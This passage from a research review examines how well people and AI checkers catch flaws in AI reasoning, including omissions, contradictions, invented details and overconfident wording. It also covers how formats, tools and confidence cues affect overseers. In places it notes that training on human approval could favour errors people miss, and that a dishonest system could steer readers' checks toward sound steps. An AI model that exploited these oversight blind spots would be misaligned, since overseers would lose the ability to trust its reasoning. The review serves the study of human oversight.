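In most of these studies of human work, the errors were not especially likely to escape notice. Students wrote the flawed proofs while trying to answer a test question, and Baxt and Schroter planted errors they thought a good reviewer should find. Experts who miss errors like these will probably miss similar ones in AI reasoning. But experts who catch them may do worse when the most obvious errors have been filtered out.

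Some of the First Proof solutions had already been through such a filter. Howlett explains that developers use additional models to check a system's work and send it back for improvement. Any error that reached the referees had therefore got past those checks, though a person may easily spot an error that a model misses. Training a model on human approval could favour errors that people overlook, and detection rates from human proofs and papers would then overstate how often people catch the model's errors.

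## Experiments that plant flaws in AI reasoning and ask readers to find them

Researchers who plant errors in AI explanations know the type and location of each flaw. They can also include sound explanations, which the trials with medical reviewers lacked, to measure how often readers raise false alarms as well as how often they catch real flaws. The clearest result so far is that readers notice contradictions and invented details much more often than missing steps.

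### A missing step in a moral argument

In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues recruited 800 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person saw one photograph, a short description of the situation, and a step-by-step explanation ending in a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. They then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

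GPT-4 wrote the explanations, and the researchers checked that they were sound before making three kinds of flawed version. In an invented example, a photograph shows a man taking an umbrella from a stand in a café, and the description says it belongs to another customer. A sound explanation might say that the man is taking the umbrella, that it belongs to someone else, that people shouldn't take other people's property without asking, and so his behaviour is wrong. Deleting the statement about the owner creates an omission. Changing it to say the umbrella is his own creates a contradiction with the rest of the argument. Adding a waiter who shouts at him, when the photograph shows no waiter, creates a fabrication.

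To make the omissions matter, Park and colleagues used a model to judge how much the verdict depended on each sentence, then removed an important one and edited the text to read smoothly without it. Half of the conditions used the majority verdict, which matched most people's judgment of the scenario in an existing dataset, and half used the opposite verdict.

| Explanation | Flagged, all readers | d′ | Flagged, majority verdict | Flagged, opposite verdict |
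|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 | 31% | 48% |
| Fabrication | 66.3% | 1.4 | 51% | 78% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 | 55% | 82% |

The d′ values measure how well readers told each kind of flawed explanation from sound ones, and are calculated from the percentages for all readers. For omissions, d′ is z(0.394) − z(0.155) = −0.27 + 1.02, or 0.75. For contradictions, it is 0.50 + 1.02, or about 1.5. If 10 of 1,000 explanations left out a crucial step and the rest were sound, readers like these would catch about four of the 10 and wrongly flag about 153 of the 990 sound ones.

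Readers can check for a contradiction by comparing two statements, and for a fabrication by comparing a statement with the photograph. An omission leaves them no statement to check. They can also supply the missing step themselves, as some of the mathematicians may have done when they accepted "The Gap".

Some readers may have noticed a missing step and decided it didn't matter. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some of the missing steps may have seemed too obvious to state. People often leave out obvious steps in conversation, so the 39.4% partly reflects what readers count as an error. The researchers found this hard to judge too. When they independently checked the sound explanations, they agreed on almost 97%, and most of their disagreements were about possible omissions.

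### Agreement and the readiness to object

Readers flagged fewer explanations of every kind, including sound ones, when the AI gave the majority verdict. They also agreed with those verdicts much more. For sound explanations, agreement averaged 5.86 out of 7 with the majority verdict and 2.54 with the opposite one. The last two columns of the table therefore roughly compare readers who agreed with the AI to readers who disagreed.

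Agreement seems to have made readers less willing to object, but no worse at telling flawed explanations from sound ones. With the majority verdict, sensitivity (d′) was about 1.25 for omissions and 1.9 for contradictions, and with the opposite verdict it was about 0.6 and 1.5. Dube and colleagues similarly found that believable conclusions in syllogisms changed people's response bias but not their sensitivity.

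Readers may even have been more sensitive when they agreed with the verdict, but the evidence is weak. With about 100 readers in each condition, the difference for omissions is only slightly larger than chance would usually produce. Some of the false alarms about unpopular verdicts may have been justified, because an argument for a verdict that most people reject probably contains something they would dispute, even if each step follows from the one before.

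An overseer who is reluctant to object will still let many flaws through. When the majority decided the verdict, 69% of omissions and 45% of contradictions went unflagged.

Across all readers, trust was closely correlated with agreement with the verdict (0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match). Readers who flagged an error tended to report less trust (−0.45) and less agreement (−0.29). These correlations can't show whether people who agreed looked less carefully, people who found an error then agreed less, or both. But Park and colleagues assigned the verdicts at random, so the lower flagging rates for majority verdicts are good evidence that the verdict itself affects whether people object.

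The quality of the reasoning also affected trust, but less than the verdict did. With the majority verdict, average trust was 4.45 for sound explanations, 3.72 for those with an omission and 3.10 for those with a contradiction. With the opposite verdict, even sound explanations averaged only 1.97, so readers trusted the system more when it gave a contradictory explanation for the majority verdict than when it gave a sound one for the opposite verdict. These figures average over explanations with confident, neutral and hesitant wording.

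### How common omissions are

AI models that check other models' reasoning also tend to miss omissions. When Park and colleagues asked a model the question they had asked people, it flagged 75% of contradictions and 82% of fabrications but only 31% of omissions. It also flagged 20% of sound explanations, so its d′ for omissions was about 0.35, roughly half the human figure. Giving human readers such a checker may therefore do little to help them catch omissions, the flaw they are most likely to miss.

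This would matter most if omissions were common in ordinary AI output, as Park and colleagues argue they are. They had a model label the errors in unaltered explanations from six models. In the first version of the paper, 36% to 42% of explanations from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an omission. In a later version with newer models, 56% to 68% did.

These estimates are shaky because they depend heavily on the model that did the labelling. People who reviewed a sample of its labels for the first version agreed with more than 90% of them. But in the later version, a model given the same labelling instructions flagged 20% of explanations that people had confirmed were sound. In a smaller test with those instructions, the model flagged an error of any kind in only 23% of GPT-5.2's explanations, barely more than it would flag if all of them were sound. Omissions may well be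 the most common flaw, but the share of real explanations with a serious one could be far below half.

### The same arithmetic in four displays

The way a solution is presented might make its errors easier to find. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, using 125 university students and worked solutions to school arithmetic problems. One problem is to find the area in square feet of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The room measures 5 feet by 10 feet, so the answer is 50. A solution with a unit error might multiply 60 inches by 120 inches and give the result in square feet.

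Each student judged ten solutions, all in the same format. One was correct, and each of the other nine contained a different type of error, such as a miscalculation, a wrong unit, a contradiction or a missing step. The students said whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

One group read plain text. The other three used interactive displays with the problem on the left and the solution on the right. The first display showed the text one step at a time, the second turned it into something like computer code, and the third drew it as a diagram with arrows from each quantity to the next.

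| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The percentages of correct verdicts are less impressive than they look because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, higher than any group's average.

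Those percentages also can't separate sensitivity from response bias. Students who read plain text got an average of 7.35 of the ten verdicts right, so they caught between 71% of the flawed solutions, if all of them recognised the correct one, and 82%, if none did. For students with the diagram, the range is 84% to 95%. The diagram group therefore caught more of the flawed solutions, but this may be partly because they were more willing to say "incorrect".

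The figures for identifying the faulty step are better evidence. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a student who flagged every solution and guessed the step would be right no more than about a quarter of the time. The rise from 66.1% to 85.2% is therefore unlikely to be explained by students being more willing to object.

Zhou and colleagues tested for differences among the four groups and report the same test statistic and p-value (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for correct verdicts, for finding the faulty step and for time. Three different measures would almost never produce the same H to two decimal places, so at least two of these results are probably copying errors. The separate comparisons of each display with plain text have their own values, and they support the improvements in verdicts and in finding the step. The evidence is strongest for the diagram and only just significant for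 the text shown one step at a time. No two formats differed significantly in time.

Zhou and colleagues' appendix breaks down the verdicts by type of error. Students usually did better with the interactive displays, but the differences among formats were not significant for any of the nine types. The researchers conclude that the benefit extends across kinds of error. That may be true, but with about 31 students per format and one solution of each type per student, the experiment could have detected only large differences. A benefit confined to a few types of error could have produced similar results, so the experiment doesn't show whether, for example, a diagram helps people notice a missing step.

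It is also unclear which part of the display helped. All three interactive versions added a short summary of the numbers in the problem and gave each quantity its own colour throughout. Students could therefore check whether a solution had used the right number without looking back through the problem, as students with plain text had to. The three displays did not differ significantly from one another, so these shared features may have mattered more than the diagram.

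The problems were for children aged roughly eight to 14, so the students could presumably have solved most of them without the AI. Finding an error is much harder for an overseer who can't work out the right answer alone.

### Six ways to write the reasoning

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, appear to have found the opposite. In their experiment, people were best at finding errors in plain step-by-step text and worse with some more structured formats.

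They prompted GPT-5 to answer a question in six standard ways. The first asks it to think step by step. The second asks it to write a plan and then carry it out. The third has it split the problem into smaller questions and answer them in order. The fourth has it adapt a general template for that kind of problem. The fifth has it make several attempts and take the most common answer, and the sixth has it answer directly.

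The questions were arithmetic problems, logic puzzles and factual questions that required combining several pieces of information. Lim and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-5 answered correctly in all six formats, then planted a wrong calculation or a false premise in some of the answers. None of the planted errors was a missing step. Fifty people each looked for errors in all six versions of one problem.

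| Format | Flawed versions flagged | Sound versions flagged | Faulty step identified | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 22 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 21 of 22 | 11 |
| Smaller questions | 24 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 19 of 21 | 11 |
| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 12 of 21 | 13 |
| Template | 26 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 12 of 23 | 7 |
| Several attempts | 43 of 46 | 13 of 104 | 30 of 41 | 0 |
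| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 3 of 24 | 15 of 25 | 3 |

The other five people saw no difference in helpfulness. The faulty-step column counts only cases where someone flagged a flawed version and named a step.

People flagged 92% to 96% of the flawed versions in every format, far more than Park and colleagues' readers did. One reason may be that they saw the same problem six times. Once they had read a sound version, they knew the right answer and could tell that a different number was wrong. An overseer rarely has a correct solution to compare with a flawed one. The planted errors were also easier kinds to notice.

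Lim and colleagues emphasise that two popular structured formats, the plan and the smaller questions, led to more false alarms than step-by-step text (19.2% and 20.8%, compared with 7.7%). But each led to only three more false alarms than step-by-step text. If the format made no difference, a gap as large as the one between step-by-step text (2 of 26) and the smaller questions (5 of 24) would occur about a quarter of the time. The gap in popularity is even less convincing, since only two votes separate the plan from step-by-step text.

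The results for locating errors are stronger. People identified the faulty step in 21 of 22 cases with step-by-step text, but in only 12 of 21 with a plan, a difference that chance would rarely produce. This may be because a wrong number in a plan can appear again when the model carries out the plan, so a reader could reasonably choose a different step from the one the researchers altered. With the smaller questions, people found the faulty step in 19 of 21 cases, about as often as with step-by-step text, so structure did not always make errors harder to locate.

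Finding an error was easier than identifying its type. Across all formats, people who had found the faulty step chose the right type of error in only 43 of 109 cases. The categories overlap somewhat, because a wrong number can look like either a bad calculation or a bad assumption. Still, an overseer who rejects a faulty step for the wrong reason might give the developer poor advice on fixing the model.

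### Changing the display or changing the argument

Zhou and colleagues displayed the same solution in four ways, adding a summary of the problem to three of them. Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 answer each question six times with different instructions, so their formats differed in length, wording and detail as well as structure, as they acknowledge.

The results therefore do not conflict. A diagram can make an argument easier to check even if asking the model to begin with a plan makes the argument harder to check. The two findings could also be combined, since the reasoning that Zhou and colleagues put into their displays was ordinary step-by-step reasoning, much like the format that did best for Lim and colleagues. It would be worth trying to ask the model for simple steps and show them beside the facts they depend on. Neither experiment tested whether that would help with Lim and colleagues'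 logic puzzles or factual questions.

The plain-text scores in the two experiments aren't directly comparable. Zhou and colleagues' students identified the faulty step 66.1% of the time and Lim and colleagues' participants 95.5%, but the students saw each problem only once. The experiments also used different errors, and the 95.5% figure excludes people who did not name a step.

### Tools for long traces

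A seven-step solution is short by current standards. Reasoning traces can run to more than a hundred steps, including false starts and corrections, and researchers have built tools to help people navigate them.

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, ReasonDiag, designed to mark suspicious steps before a person starts reading. It splits the reasoning trace into sentences and uses a language model to identify which earlier sentences each one depends on. It then checks factual claims against web search results. To check the logic, it translates each step and its premises into formal statements and uses a program called a solver to test whether the step follows. The reader sees a map of the trace with suspicious steps in red and lines connecting them to the later steps that rely on them.

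This method could in principle catch omissions that people miss, because the solver rejects any step that needs an unstated assumption, even a minor one. But sound reasoning also leaves many assumptions unstated, so such a strict test will raise many false alarms. On 13 traces that people had checked sentence by sentence, the tool flagged 80% of the errors on average, but only 31% of its flags were correct. When the researchers simply asked GPT-5 whether each sentence was wrong, it flagged 66% of the errors, and 43% of its flags were correct.

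Chen and colleagues argue that a missed error is worse than a false alarm, because a false alarm wastes only the time it takes the reader to check one step. That is reasonable if readers do check. But if seven flags in ten are false, readers may start to dismiss them, or may accept a false one because the tool marked it in red.

Sixteen people tried the tool on two traces. A mathematics student followed the red lines back from the final answer of a 97-step calculation and found a step where the model wrote that it needed to borrow from the thousands column but did not reduce the digit there. Another user, reading a trace about baseball statistics, noticed that the model first gave a figure with the words "but I'm not sure" and later treated it as established. This is a "certainly works" inference gap spread across a long text. The participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors,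 but Chen and colleagues did not measure how many errors people found with and without it, so the rating is evidence only that people liked the tool.

Studies need to measure how well readers judge answers, because a display can improve understanding without improving judgment. In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) gave 18 people three reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. Each person read one as plain text, one as expandable blocks and one as a timeline, with summaries in both visual versions. People tended to describe the model's strategy better with the visual versions, and they found the task easier. But when they judged whether the model's answer was correct, 17 of the 18 were right with plain text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline.

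The questions were easy and the researchers planted no errors, so there was little room for improvement. More worryingly, people gave the same reasoning a median score of 5 out of 5 for logical soundness when they saw it as blocks, compared with 4 as plain text. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance, but it would also fit with a neat layout making an argument seem better than it is.

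### When readers know to look for an error

In all three experiments with planted flaws, the researchers asked readers about errors, so the readers knew there might be one. Almost every explanation that Zhou and colleagues' students read did contain an error. None of the experiments had a comparison group that read the same explanations without being asked about errors, so we can't tell how much the question raised detection rates.

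Signal detection theory gives some idea of how large the effect could be. Park and colleagues' readers flagged 15.5% of sound explanations. People who are just trying to use an AI's answer probably object much less often. If they objected to only 2% of sound explanations but were equally good at telling flawed ones from sound ones, they would notice about 10% of omissions instead of 39%, and about 29% of contradictions instead of 69%. They would notice even fewer if they also read less carefully.

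More specific instructions might help, at least for AI checkers. When Park and colleagues gave a model definitions of omission, contradiction and fabrication, it flagged 79% of omissions, up from 31%, while its false-alarm rate stayed at 20%. Its d′ for omissions rose from about 0.35 to 1.65, so it had become better at recognising omissions, not just more likely to object.

When the instructions also told the model to check for a missing premise, it flagged 90% of omissions but also half of the sound explanations. Its d′ for omissions fell to about 1.3, and it caught fewer contradictions and fabrications than it had with the definitions alone. People might respond differently. Knowing what an omission is could help them spot one, but if they are told to find a missing premise, they nearly always can, because almost every argument leaves something out.

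## Whether readers discount weak reasoning and excess confidence when nobody asks them to check

Most people who read an AI's explanation are deciding what to believe or do, and nobody has told them to look for an error. Researchers usually can't count the flaws these readers notice, so they measure how far an explanation changes readers' beliefs, or how often readers accept the AI's answer, and infer from this whether bad reasoning made the explanation less convincing.

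This inference is weak, because people can accept a badly supported answer for several reasons. Some don't notice the flaw. Some notice it but become more confident in the answer anyway, perhaps because they think the AI is usually right. Others pay little attention to the reasons and take smooth, assured prose as a sign that the AI is sure of its answer. The results would look much the same in each case, but the remedies would differ. For example, pointing out the flaw could help readers who missed it, but not those who noticed it and accepted the answer anyway.

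Readers can sometimes be right to notice a flaw in an argument and still move towards its conclusion. If a good doctor recommends a treatment and gives a poor reason for it, the recommendation is still some evidence that the treatment works. But an overseer who has to judge the reasoning can't give it credit for coming from a reliable source.

### False reasons for news headlines

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines each, from 1 for "definitely false" to 5 for "definitely true". After each rating, an AI system labelled the headline true or false, and participants could change their rating. About half of the participants saw only this verdict, while the rest also saw an explanation of it written by GPT-3. Roughly half of the explanations defended a wrong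 verdict. The researchers call these explanations deceptive, but GPT-3 was only completing a sentence such as "This is TRUE because".

One false headline was that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza" on 2 April. According to the explanation, the headline was true because the organisation was about to launch a nationwide bus tour for an abortion campaign. Even if the tour were real, it would not show that anyone had announced an event by that name.

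The table shows people's average ratings after they saw the AI's verdict, calculated from the paper's regression results.

| What the AI gave | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict only | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Correct verdict and explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong verdict only | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong verdict and explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

Most of the harm came from the wrong verdict, which by itself raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01. Adding an explanation moved both ratings another 0.25 points in the wrong direction, enough that people rated false headlines slightly above true ones. Danry and colleagues report larger figures for true headlines because they treat some of the regression's adjustment terms as whole effects.

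The researchers also report that explanations of wrong verdicts were more persuasive than explanations of correct ones, changing people's ratings by 0.40 points more for true headlines and 0.29 more for false ones. However, this comparison probably favours explanations of wrong verdicts. Someone who rates a true headline 4 can move only one point when the AI confirms it, but three points when the AI contradicts it. If people's first ratings tended to be right, explanations of wrong verdicts had more room to change those ratings, even if the explanations were no better as arguments.

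### Reasons that do not establish the verdict

Danry and colleagues broke each explanation into premises and a conclusion to decide whether it was logically valid. Some explanations were valid and others were not. Readers can object to an invalid argument without knowing the facts, but they need to know them to reject a valid argument with false premises.

In the study behind the preprint *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing* (2024), people believed the wrong verdict on false headlines less when the explanation was invalid (β = −0.35, p = 0.02). For true headlines, there was no reliable difference (p = 0.13). The preprint says that invalid explanations increased belief in false headlines, although its coefficient is negative. The published version corrects the wording.

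The −0.35 measures the gap between valid and invalid explanations of wrong verdicts after adjusting for a small difference among explanations of correct ones. Adding up all the terms in the regression table gives false headlines an average rating of 2.58 with a valid explanation and 2.35 with an invalid one, a small gap on a scale from 1 to 5. True headlines averaged 2.48 with a valid explanation and 2.46 with an invalid one, so invalid reasons lowered belief in them about as much as valid ones did. The paper's text gives the coefficient for true headlines as −0.31, but the table gives +0.31, and only the positive figure produces these averages.

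The result also warrants caution for two other reasons. Each headline had only one explanation for the wrong verdict, so the headlines with invalid explanations may have been less believable to begin with. The text describes an analysis of people who saw explanations, but the table lists 11,780 ratings, the total for everyone who rated headlines. If the table is right, about half of those ratings came from people who never saw the explanations.

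Another 610 people did the same task with trivia statements, and validity made no reliable difference to their ratings. That could be evidence against the main result, but not all the trivia statements were labeled correctly. Flight recorders are orange, yet an example in the preprint treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive.

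Nobody asked the participants whether the reasons supported the verdicts, or where an argument went wrong. Danry and colleagues suggest that some participants may have noticed that the explanation didn't connect to the verdict. That is plausible, but participants could also have discounted an invalid explanation because they doubted a premise, or because it seemed to be about something else. The main result is weak evidence that invalid reasoning led some participants to discount an explanation, and it can't show how many saw what was wrong with the reasoning.

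People who did better on trick questions that invite a quick wrong answer were not reliably better at resisting the AI's wrong verdicts. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were slightly better protected against a wrong verdict, but a false explanation seems to have removed most of that protection. With a wrong verdict alone, belief in false headlines was 0.16 points lower for each standard deviation of self-rated knowledge. With an explanation as well, it was only 0.05 points lower. Danry and colleagues conclude that false explanations misled these people more easily, but the regression table shows that they were still no more gullible than everyone else. Some people may also have felt knowledgeable because they had just read an explanation.

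### Explanations that refute their own answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment closer to ordinary chatbot use. In it, 308 people each answered eight difficult factual questions after reading replies from Theta, a fictional AI system. The researchers had prepared the replies using ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Its replies included an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The researchers recorded how often people's answers matched Theta's.

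| What the reply contained | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People shown only Theta's answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This reflects the choice of questions, since the researchers had kept only those that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

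If each disagreement with Theta counts as a flag, d′ was about −0.3 for answers alone and −0.2 with explanations, about 0.15 with sources, and 0.1 with both explanations and sources. A negative value means that people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. None of these values is far from zero, so people could hardly tell Theta's right answers from its wrong ones in any condition. Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept Theta's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

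Explaining a wrong answer also made people much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, which is one of the easiest ways for an ordinary user to expose a weak argument. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65.3% of people wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 27.6% when it added an explanation.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered "yes" when asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. A reader could find the error with a rough division and no outside knowledge.

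People accepted Theta's wrong answer 69.7% of the time even when its explanation contradicted itself and refuted that answer, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions evidently led some people to reject the answer, and 19 participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta when its replies were contradictory. On a seven-point scale of how well each reply justified its answer, contradictory explanations averaged 5.13, not far below the 5.59 for consistent ones.

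The 13.6-point gap does not isolate the effect of contradictions on readers. Kim and colleagues did not insert the contradictions themselves, so the gap comes from comparing three questions with the others. The explanations for those three also contained the facts needed to work out the right answer. In one, Theta claimed that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. Someone who looked only at the two numbers would get the question right without deciding that Theta's argument was flawed. A contradiction that didn't reveal the answer might have led fewer people to reject Theta's answer.

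When Park and colleagues asked readers about errors, the readers flagged 69% of contradictions. The two figures measure different things, since someone can notice a contradiction and still think the answer is right. The moral arguments also differed greatly from the trivia questions. Still, the contrast is what one would expect if people check explanations much less when they are only trying to answer a question.

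Sources may have helped partly by giving people a reason to check. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. People chose whether to click, so those who did may already have been more careful. Most participants (189 of 308) opened none of the links they saw. The researchers had found the sources to be real, relevant and generally accurate, which can't be assumed of an AI's citations.

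### Noticing a flaw and agreeing anyway

To find out whether people move towards a conclusion despite noticing a flaw, researchers would need to know what each person believed before and after reading the argument, and whether they noticed the flaw. Danry and colleagues recorded beliefs before and after, but didn't ask about flaws. Park and colleagues asked about flaws and agreement, but not what people thought of the photographed behaviour before reading the AI's explanation.

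In Park and colleagues' study, people who missed the flaw in an explanation agreed with the verdict and trusted the system almost as much as people who read a sound explanation. On a seven-point scale, their agreement averaged 4.08 and their trust 3.12, compared with 4.21 and 3.23 for people who read sound explanations. People who read a flawed explanation and flagged a flaw gave lower ratings, 3.30 for agreement and 1.99 for trust.

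Noticing a flaw went with a larger drop in trust than in agreement. This makes sense because a bad argument gives readers good reason to doubt the system that produced it, but often little reason to abandon a moral judgment they already hold. Someone might be certain that taking another customer's umbrella is wrong and still object to a bad argument for that conclusion. An average agreement of 3.30 therefore doesn't mean that a faulty argument persuaded people who had noticed the flaw.

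Missing a flaw matters most when the reader then relies on the answer. Of the people who read an explanation with a missing step, 27.5% failed to flag it and also gave a rating of at least 5 for agreement or trust. The figure was lower for contradictions (14.5%) and invented details (13.0%), mostly because fewer people missed those flaws. Among those who missed a flaw, about 45% gave a high rating when it was an omission, 47% when it was a contradiction and 39% when it was an invented detail, so an overlooked contradiction seems to do about as much harm as an overlooked omission.

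### Asking instead of telling

An AI system could prompt readers to check an argument by asking them about it. Danry and colleagues tested this in an earlier experiment, *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023). They had 204 people judge whether the reasons in short statements supported the claims. Some people had no help, some saw an AI's explanation of whether the reasoning was valid, and some saw that explanation reworded as a question. People who saw the question were better at recognising logically flawed statements than people who had no help and people who saw the explanation, even though the explanations were always correct.

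Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you* gives the example of a statement that violent video games cause aggression because one player stabbed another after losing a game. The AI then asks whether one aggressive player means that anyone who plays a violent game will be aggressive. Most readers know that the answer is no, and answering the question helps them see that a single case doesn't establish a general claim.

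Asking people a question worked better than telling them the answer, possibly because people can accept or dismiss an explanation without thinking about it, whereas a question leaves them to draw the conclusion themselves. The result also fits the earlier finding that people judge an argument's strength better when they have to rate it separately from the truth of its premises.

The question in the example is also a strong hint, because whoever wrote it had already found the flaw and worded the question so that it almost answers itself. An AI system that has overlooked a gap in its own argument can't ask about that gap, and a dishonest one could ask about a sound step instead. Danry and colleagues acknowledge in their later paper that deceptive systems could exploit questions in this way. Having a separate checker add questions to an explanation seems more promising, provided the checker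 is good at finding the flaws that people miss. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, design guidance based partly on the 2023 experiment, recommends such questions but warns developers that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with real users.

### How sure readers think the AI is

The flaws discussed so far have mostly been in the reasons. In the "certainly works" version of the drug-trial summary, the reasons were accurate and pointed in roughly the right direction, but the conclusion was far too confident. A reader can discount such a conclusion only by working out how much confidence it deserves.

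*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared how likely people thought an AI's answers were to be right with the probabilities the model itself assigned to them. A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers before it writes one, and these can track its accuracy fairly well. Users normally see only the text, which may sound equally sure whether the model gave its answer a probability of 46% or 95%.

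The calibration gap is the difference between the model's confidence and the reader's estimate of it. Steyvers and colleagues also measured a discrimination gap, which is how much worse readers are than the model at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It accurately gives 50 of its answers an 80% probability of being right and the other 50 a 40% probability, so 60 answers are right. If all 100 explanations sound equally confident and a reader thinks each answer is 85% likely to be right, the reader overestimates the model's accuracy by 25 percentage points and can't tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

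A general disclaimer could fix only the first of these problems. If the model opened every explanation with "I may be wrong", the reader might lower every estimate to 60%. The average would be right, but the reader would still be unable to tell the strong answers from the weak ones. For the reader to tell them apart, the model would have to sound doubtful only about the second group of answers.

The experiments involved 301 people and three models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from many academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. People saw each question with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. When they saw the models' usual explanations, they tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

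Part of this overestimate may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues selected them to cover a wide range of model confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Someone who had found chatbots more reliable than that would overestimate their accuracy here, even after reading every explanation carefully. This wouldn't explain the discrimination gap, however, because a reader who is too optimistic about every answer can still rank the answers by how likely they are to be right.

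In a second set of experiments, the researchers had the models write each explanation at three lengths and with three levels of expressed confidence. People gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer, although the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. The added text, like the neuroscience that made bad explanations of psychology more satisfying, did not give people better grounds for belief.

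Both gaps narrowed in the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, meaning it was doubtful when the model gave its answer a low probability and assured when it gave a high one. Readers could therefore use signs of uncertainty when they had them, and much of their original error came from explanations whose wording did not reflect the model's probabilities.

This is encouraging, but it isn't evidence that people became better at judging reasoning. The prompts placed the expression of confidence at the start of the explanation, so a reader could adjust their trust after an opening such as "I am not sure" and ignore everything after it. A model's confidence in an answer can also differ from the support its stated reasons provide. Suppose the drug in the small trial was well known, and the model had learned from much larger studies that it works. The model could accurately report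 95% confidence that the drug works, even though the 40 patients it cited provide almost no support for that conclusion. An overseer who relied on the 95% would be right that the drug works but would overestimate how well the cited trial supports that conclusion.

### Confident wording

The Scientific American opinion article *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* uses "epistemia" for the mistake of treating plausible language as a substitute for truth. It attributes this mistake to people's habit of trusting fluent speakers. Steyvers and colleagues' finding about length fits that explanation, but it doesn't show whether confident prose also makes people less likely to notice flaws in an argument.

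Park and colleagues tested this by randomly giving each explanation one of three tones without changing its argument. Hedged versions used words such as "might" and "perhaps", neutral ones used words such as "likely", and confident ones used phrases such as "without doubt" and "it is evident that".

| Tone | Explanations flagged | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
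| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Confident wording made people flag fewer explanations but had no significant effect on agreement or trust. In a regression that accounted for the type of error and the difficulty of each scenario, confident wording cut the odds of a flag by about 39% compared with neutral wording (β = −0.49). The raw gap of 6.5 points between the neutral and confident versions could be due to chance, so the evidence for an effect comes mainly from the regression.

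Park and colleagues describe this as a loss of error detection, but the percentages for the three tones seem to include sound explanations as well as flawed ones. They are close to the average for all explanations, of which people flagged about 47%, while people flagged an average of about 58% of the flawed ones. Some of the flags that confident wording prevented may therefore have been false alarms.

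If so, confident wording may have made people more reluctant to object without making them worse at telling flawed explanations from sound ones. Agreement with the verdict seemed to affect them in the same way. Park and colleagues report that tone had the greatest effect for missing steps, which might mean that confident wording made omissions harder to recognise. But they don't report a test of whether the effect differed between kinds of explanation. In either case, an overseer reading confident text would let more flaws through.

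Confidence raised people's estimates in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments but left agreement unchanged here, most likely because the questions were so different. Few people could have known the answers to Steyvers and colleagues' academic questions, so the AI's apparent confidence was one of the few clues they had. Almost everyone has a view on whether someone in a photograph is behaving badly, and a phrase such as "without doubt" gives them little reason to change it. Overseers who review work beyond their own knowledge are more like the readers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments.

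The models in these experiments on belief and confidence are old. GPT-3 wrote the explanations of the headlines, and GPT-4o is the newest model that Kim and colleagues or Steyvers and colleagues used. Park and colleagues examined the wording of newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across six models, about 35% to 50% of explanations contained confident terms such as "definitely", and 24% to 48% contained hedges. Both kinds of wording may be less common in ordinary use, because two of the three prompts asked the models to state how certain they were.

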